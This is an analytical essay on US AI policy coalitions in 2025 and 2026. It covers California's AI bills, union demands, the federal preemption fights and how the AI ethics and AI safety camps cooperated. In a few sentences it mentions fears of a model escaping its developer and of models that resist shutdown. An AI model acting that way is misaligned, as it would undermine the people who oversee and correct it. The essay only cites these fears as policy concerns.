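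One compulsory audit did become law in 2026. SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Neither camp's central fear was behind the law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other state requires such audits. Groups for children and parents were also prominent among the supporters of SB 53.

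### What the unions asked for

Labour was the most important link between the two coalitions. In 2026, when the unions could set the agenda, they pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills of their own and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven.

The best-known bill is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. California employers may no longer rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must tell the worker afterwards. The worker can also ask what data the employer used. No other state bans purely automated firing. CalChamber led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad.

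AB 1018 failed after losing its audits, some of its coverage of education and most of its duties towards people who received a favourable decision. FastDemocracy records that it was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August. The session ended the next day without one, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead. California therefore has new rights for workers fired by software, but not the rights that AB 1018 would have given tenants rejected by software.

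These results count against the strong claim. The unions had sided with the safety camp for two years, first on SB 1047 and then on SB 53. When they had leverage over the governor, they used it on firing, workplace surveillance and patient care. After the signing, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state federation, said the remaining work was "especially to regulate AI in healthcare" and to demand human oversight. The safety camp also uses the phrase "human oversight", but Gonzalez was talking about nurses and other workers, not about a model escaping its developer.

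A union can be expected to put its members first, and its leaders might also worry privately about catastrophe. But if joint campaigns had changed labour's priorities, the change would probably have shown up in the nine bills.

### New York and Colorado

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that kept the 72-hour deadline, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and set 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

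Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that supported AB 1018, called the bill similar to Colorado's law. In 2025 Colorado's legislators delayed the start of their law by five months, to the end of June 2026, StateScoop reported. The delay gave opponents another chance, during the 2026 legislative session, to change the law before any company had to follow it.

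Weakened bills on catastrophe became law in California and New York, while general bills on discrimination stalled in California and were delayed in Colorado. The number of organisations each bill would regulate explains this better than the idea that legislators take the safety camp's fears more seriously. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very rich companies, and nine groups registered against it. AB 1018 would have affected landlords, hospitals, banks, courts and the state itself, and more than 80 groups registered against it. SB 947, which succeeded, covers only employers and only a few of their decisions. Both kinds of law also face federal attempts to override them.

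### Specialists or rivals?

The coalitions may overlap little simply because groups specialise. A group that campaigns on water wouldn't usually register a position on a school meals bill, and its absence wouldn't mean the two causes were opposed. Similarly, a fair housing group may take no position on SB 53 because frontier models are outside its expertise, and a biosecurity group may take no position on AB 1018 because that bill is outside its own.

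Chance alone could produce an overlap of about this size. If 300 organisations follow AI bills in Sacramento and each bill's supporters are a random selection from them, about ten should appear on both lists (54 × 57 ÷ 300). With 500 organisations, the expected number falls to about six, which matches the actual overlap. Nobody knows how many organisations follow these bills, so the overlap alone can't show that the camps avoid each other.

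The lack of open conflict is also evidence that the camps specialise. Although they quarrelled in 2023, the official lists show no safety groups opposing AB 1018 and no civil rights groups opposing SB 53. Some would have done so if the camps were rivals in the legislature. The opponents of both bills are overwhelmingly businesses, professional bodies and public institutions.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for some of the absences. Oakland Privacy registered support for both bills using volunteers, since adding a name takes little more than a letter. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, both large national organisations, supported AB 1018 but not SB 53. The Future of Life Institute did the reverse. These groups could have sent a second letter. They may have decided that the other bill was outside their remit, that signing would damage their credibility or lose them goodwill,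 or that the bill wasn't important enough.

Specialisation is hard to separate from the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, because people choose a specialism partly for how much they think it matters. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone is unlikely to found a group that works on tenant screening, and the group they do found will look like an ordinary specialist. So specialisation can explain why the coalitions differ even if their members disagree about priorities.

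The supporters of other bills could help distinguish between the explanations. SB 7 and AB 1018 were both about automated decisions. If they also shared only a handful of supporters, the small overlap between SB 53 and AB 1018 would look like a normal result of groups having time for only a few bills. If they shared half their supporters, subject matter would mostly explain which groups backed which bills. AB 1405 would be even more informative, because a registry of auditors is useful to both camps and is neither camp's specialty. A safety group that registered support for AB 1405 but took no position on AB 1018 would be backing a shared tool without taking up the other camp's cause.

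## Alliances in the US fight over overriding state AI laws

The supporters of California's catastrophe and discrimination bills mostly lobbied separately, but in May 2025 both groups faced a common threat when Republicans in Congress put a provision in the federal budget bill that would have stopped every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. The provision would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53 and Colorado from enforcing its law against algorithmic discrimination.

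### Why a common opponent helps

Before this fight began, Transformer argued that the technology industry gained from the quarrel between the camps. The writer counted thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI and noted that Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, was urging people to worry about current problems instead of "speculative future risks". The writer doubted that Meta cared much about present harms and suspected it of stoking the infighting to prevent regulation. The article has no direct evidence of such a plan. Even without one, legislators who hear two groups of advocates dismiss each other's fears have an easy excuse to do nothing.

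Groups with a common opponent also don't need to agree on priorities. If Congress threatened to close the audit office in the earlier example, the tenants' union and the biosecurity charity could defend it without discussing how to divide its audits, because both would lose all of them if it closed.

If such alliances work this way, they should be about as broad as the threat, and they should weaken when the opponent offers one member something it wants. The fight over preemption provides evidence on both points.

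### The ten-year moratorium

The House version of the moratorium covered state and local laws on "AI models", "AI systems" and "automated decision systems". Laws like SB 53 regulate models and laws like Colorado's regulate automated decisions, so the moratorium threatened both the AI safety and AI ethics camps.

Five days after a House committee passed a measure to override state AI laws, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and 140 other organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which asked Congress to reject the measure. The other signatories included the Leadership Conference, the National Fair Housing Alliance, several large unions, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had defended the government's AI testing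 centre, also signed.

Two days later, Encode helped lead another letter with 77 groups, alongside three organisations that campaign for children and young people, according to Common Sense Media (2025). These are the main joint letters of 2025:

| Date | Led by | Signatories | Safety-minded groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | 141 | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
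| 21 May | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 | Encode |
| 12 June | Leadership Conference | More than 50 | None |
| 19 November | Demand Progress | More than 250 | Encode, The Alliance for Secure AI |

Demand Progress and its allies wrote mainly about present harms, citing chatbots having sexual conversations with children, biased decisions in health care, and fake intimate images of women and girls. Near the end, they added that uncontrolled AI could lead "even to large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the production of biological weapons. That sentence could persuade a safety advocate to sign, and a fair housing lawyer who objected to it could still sign because of the focus on present harms.

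The signatories wrote that the budget bill contained other provisions "on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other", but that they were united on this one. The bill also dealt with tax and health care, so the remark doesn't show that they disagreed about AI. It does show that the organisers had not tried to settle anything beyond the moratorium.

The Senate's version would have made states choose between broadband funding and their AI laws. Demand Progress explained in *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* that the bill's supporters had added this condition to get around Senate rules. The change created more opponents, which fits the idea that an alliance grows as the threat grows. When the Leadership Conference wrote to senators in June, its co-signatories included the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which works on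 internet access.

Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the NAACP and Color Of Change had also signed the letter. Writing for themselves, the civil rights groups left out the safety camp's fears about weapons and loss of control, although the Leadership Conference had signed the May letter that included them. They argued from discrimination, pointing out that six of the seven people whom facial recognition was known to have misidentified were Black.

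In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote was so lopsided, and the measure had so many opponents, that nobody can show that joint work by the two AI camps made the difference. State officials of both parties, who had their own powers to protect, had also campaigned against it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* begins with the National Conference of State Legislatures, which complained about federal overreach.

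### How much of the safety camp joined

Only two of the 141 signatories in May clearly came from the safety camp, which campaigns about the most capable AI models, and neither was typical of it. Encode often works on children's safety, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its subject as AI policy in general. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Redwood Research did not sign, though all three had supported California bills on AI catastrophes.

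Their absence doesn't mean they supported the moratorium, since they may have lobbied alone or the organisers may not have asked them. There are also far fewer safety organisations than unions and civil rights groups, so any fair sample of American advocacy groups would include only a handful. But the list can't show that the two camps joined forces as a whole. It is better evidence that a broad progressive alliance was willing to include two groups with other interests.

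Encode also joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition in helping to organise a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the signatories. Safety advocates therefore seem more closely linked to child safety groups than to the civil rights groups central to the ethics camp.

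Children's safety can unite AI ethics and AI safety advocates because it is nearly everyone's second priority. A researcher who fears extinction and a lawyer who fights housing discrimination can both campaign against chatbots that encourage self-harm without either conceding that the other's main cause matters more.

### The same alliance in November

That autumn, House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported.

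Demand Progress revived its May letter, with much of the same wording, as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). All but two of the 141 organisations that signed in May signed again. The California branch of the National Organization for Women did not, though its national body did. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign either, but it still opposed preemption, and MacKenzie publicised a separate letter on its behalf in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

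Demand Progress kept 139 of 141 signatories for six months. This may be partly because an organisation that has already approved a text can approve an almost identical one in minutes, but it still suggests that Demand Progress had a network it could call on again.

More than 100 organisations joined for the first time. They included the AI Now Institute, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, OPERA America, several anti-nuclear groups and a campaign against a data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota. These groups would probably rank the harms of AI differently. In Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), policy director Emily Peterson-Cassin named their shared opponent as "Big Tech executives" and their allies in Washington.

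Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law is invalid. The order criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name. It also directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety.

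That exemption benefited the groups most useful for holding the alliance together. A parents' organisation that only wanted to protect chatbot laws could now reasonably stop worrying. The order contained no such exemption for rules on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

### What each camp might trade

The moratorium of 2025 was easy to oppose together because it gave neither camp anything in return. In 2026 the supporters of preemption became more willing to bargain. In January, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and allied groups asked Congress for a "temporary" federal override while it worked out a lasting national policy. Two more detailed proposals followed:

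| Proposal | State laws affected | What the federal government would add |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | All laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, for ten years | No comparable protections |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws related to AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

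The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it ran to 269 pages and would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The previous year, the safety camp had failed to get California to require this kind of independent audit for the most capable models.

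The draft would have had almost the reverse effect on state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the override would cover laws "related to AI development". It would probably have suspended SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply to companies that develop advanced models. California's SB 947, which limits how employers use software to fire people, would have been more likely to survive. The override would have covered only part of a law like AB 1018, which gave duties to both developers and the businesses using their software.

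The draft would have replaced state rules on catastrophic risks with federal ones. It might have spared some state rules on unfair decisions, but it offered less in place of any it suspended. Whether this favours the safety camp depends on whether one counts the state laws that camp would lose or the protection it would end up with.

Both sides criticised the draft. Tech Times reported that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to freezing state laws. A safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These objections differ, because a sponsor could answer the safety group by strengthening the audits without addressing a union's objection to losing state laws.

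Senate negotiators offered more. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they wanted to override state AI laws and give the government power to stop the release of a dangerous model. They also wanted to impose a duty of care on companies, which usually means requiring reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty could cover discrimination, but only if the final text or the courts counted it as a relevant harm.

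A safety organisation might reasonably accept this trade, because a dangerous model released in Texas can do just as much damage in California, and a national power to block the model is worth more than a state's power to fine its developer $1 million. The tenants' union has less reason to accept it. Landlords, employers and benefit offices operate locally, and states have been more willing than Congress to regulate them. The union would give up the state laws it had in exchange for a power that officials would probably never use on tenant-scoring software.

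The ethics camp and its allies have said fairly clearly what they would accept. In both Demand Progress letters, signatories wanted federal protections that states could exceed, which preemption would prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) similarly opposed overriding "stronger" state laws, whether through the defence bill or separately. The Leadership Conference told senators that no edits could make the moratorium acceptable. But it objected partly because Congress had not yet adopted comprehensive safeguards with civil rights groups, which leaves some room for a bargain if Congress did so.

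It is less clear what the safety camp would give up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained that many safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs because little else had seemed possible. If Congress is now willing to consider blocking models, losing a state transparency law matters less. That is a reason to expect safety groups to be tempted, but not evidence that any of them has agreed to sacrifice Colorado's law.

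The number of signatories on the joint letters could also be misleading, because a small group may affect a negotiation more by leaving an alliance than it did by joining. If two safety groups left an alliance of 250 to support a bill, 248 members would remain. But the bill's sponsors could then present it as the serious answer to catastrophic risk, and the remaining members would find it harder to dismiss as a gift to industry.

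### Rival agendas

Each camp's priorities are clearer from what it asks for when it is not defending state laws. In July 2025, between the two fights over preemption, the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose Trump's AI agenda. Members included DAIR, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee and the Center for Democracy and Technology, along with unions and environmental groups. The member list doesn't include Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation or any organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. The organisers may not have invited them, or they may have declined.

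A year later, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with a single request. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research and that the resulting systems could become too powerful to understand or control. In November 2026, Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| | People's AI Action Plan | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's outline |
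|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Unions, civil rights, consumer, climate and technology groups | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The head of one AI company |
| Main worry | Corporate power over work, public services and the environment | AI research speeding up beyond human control | Misuse and loss of control |
| Main request | Rules that put the public before company profits | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research | Outside testing, evaluators inside companies, power to block risky training |
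| Who should decide | Workers, teachers, patients and affected communities | Governments, with companies' cooperation | Government officials |

All three would let someone tell an AI company to stop. The organisations behind the People's plan want communities to be able to decide that "some AI technologies are never used at all", with places such as schools, immigration offices and police departments in mind. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a training run. A hospital that refused to let software replace its nurses would satisfy the organisations' demand but do nothing to meet Amodei's.

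The People's plan is also evidence against Brian Chen's fear that a shared language of safety would lead advocates to stop asking for bans. Chen's own institute, Data & Society, joined the plan, which keeps outright refusal as an option, two months after signing a letter with Encode. The ethics camp didn't soften its own demands while jointly defending state laws. In October 2026, AI Now co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of the state's data centre moratorium.

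### When the opponent asks for regulation

The common-opponent argument depends on the two camps seeing the same opponent. This was simple when companies were asking for no rules, but became harder in 2026, when people at the companies began asking for rules with help from Encode. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) names Encode as one of two non-profits supporting *Pacing the Frontier*. A safety advocate could see the signatories as brave insiders, but many in the ethics camp saw the same industry asking to write its own regulations.

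In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, DAIR founder Timnit Gebru dismissed current talk of existential risk as "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". Gebru linked it to the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted and to their plans to go public. The interview concerned the companies' rhetoric in general, not the wording of the employees' statement. Gebru compared that rhetoric with the 2023 pause letter, and the criticism had barely changed since then.

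DAIR had signed both of Demand Progress' letters, which included a passage about biological weapons. If joint work on preemption had changed how DAIR's founder, Gebru, ranked the dangers, a long interview a year after the second letter would have been a natural place to say so. Gebru is only one person, and an unusually committed critic, but this comparison is about as direct as the public evidence offers, and it counts against the strong claim.

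AI Now Institute's *Press* page summarises comments by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended established risk assessment methods. Kate Brennan, another of its directors, tried to move a discussion of AI rules from "abstract risk" to harms that companies were already causing. Khlaaf's remarks leave plenty of room for cooperation with the safety camp on testing, but neither comment suggests that AI Now had adopted that camp's priorities.

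Others accepted some of the argument but objected to who was making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with an earlier essay by Amodei that commercial competition could make the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complained more broadly that two industry letters seemed to contradict each other but pointed to the same future. Scepticism wasn't confined to the ethics camp. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's November outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

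Pielemeier compared *Pacing the Frontier* with three other open letters from the autumn of 2026, two on independent evaluation and one on human rights. All four treated independent oversight as essential, but their organisers had worked separately, few people had signed more than one, and their priorities differed. Pielemeier has an interest in calling for more coordination, as director of the Global Network Initiative, which helped run the project behind the human rights letter, but the finding matches the evidence from California.

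### Alliance, coalition or movement

Members of a defensive alliance only have to agree on what to stop. A standing coalition also has a shared agenda, and its members keep working together when there is no threat. In a merged movement, people would no longer group themselves by which harm they put first.

The joint letters of 2025 came from a defensive alliance. Part of it looks more permanent, since Demand Progress was able to bring back nearly every signatory and about half the members of the People's plan also signed the November letter. But the part that stayed together between fights consisted of ethics, labour, consumer and environmental groups, and did not include the safety organisations.

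The best candidate for a standing coalition across the camps is the group behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Common Cause. These groups were supporting a positive statement rather than opposing a bill. SAG-AFTRA had backed California's SB 1047 but was not listed as a supporter of SB 53. Since it later endorsed the declaration, its interest in the safety camp's cause may have lasted longer than its absence from the SB 53 list suggests.

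However, the declaration brought in little of the ethics camp. Of the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of its website, only five were also in the People's plan: the teachers' union, Public Citizen, Ekō, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project. The 42 include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, but not AI Now, DAIR or the Leadership Conference. The safety camp seems to have found it easier to ally with unions and religious conservatives than with the researchers who criticised it in 2023. The phrase "keeping humans in charge" is also vague enough that a teacher could take it to be about classrooms, while a safety researcher could take it to be about models that resist shutdown.

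A serious federal offer would test these relationships better than another statement. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new Congress could, for example, offer the power to block dangerous models on condition that states give up their discrimination laws. If safety organisations refused, and said that the loss of those laws was the reason, they would be giving up a power they want for the sake of the ethics camp's priorities, which nothing they signed in 2025 or 2026 required them to do.
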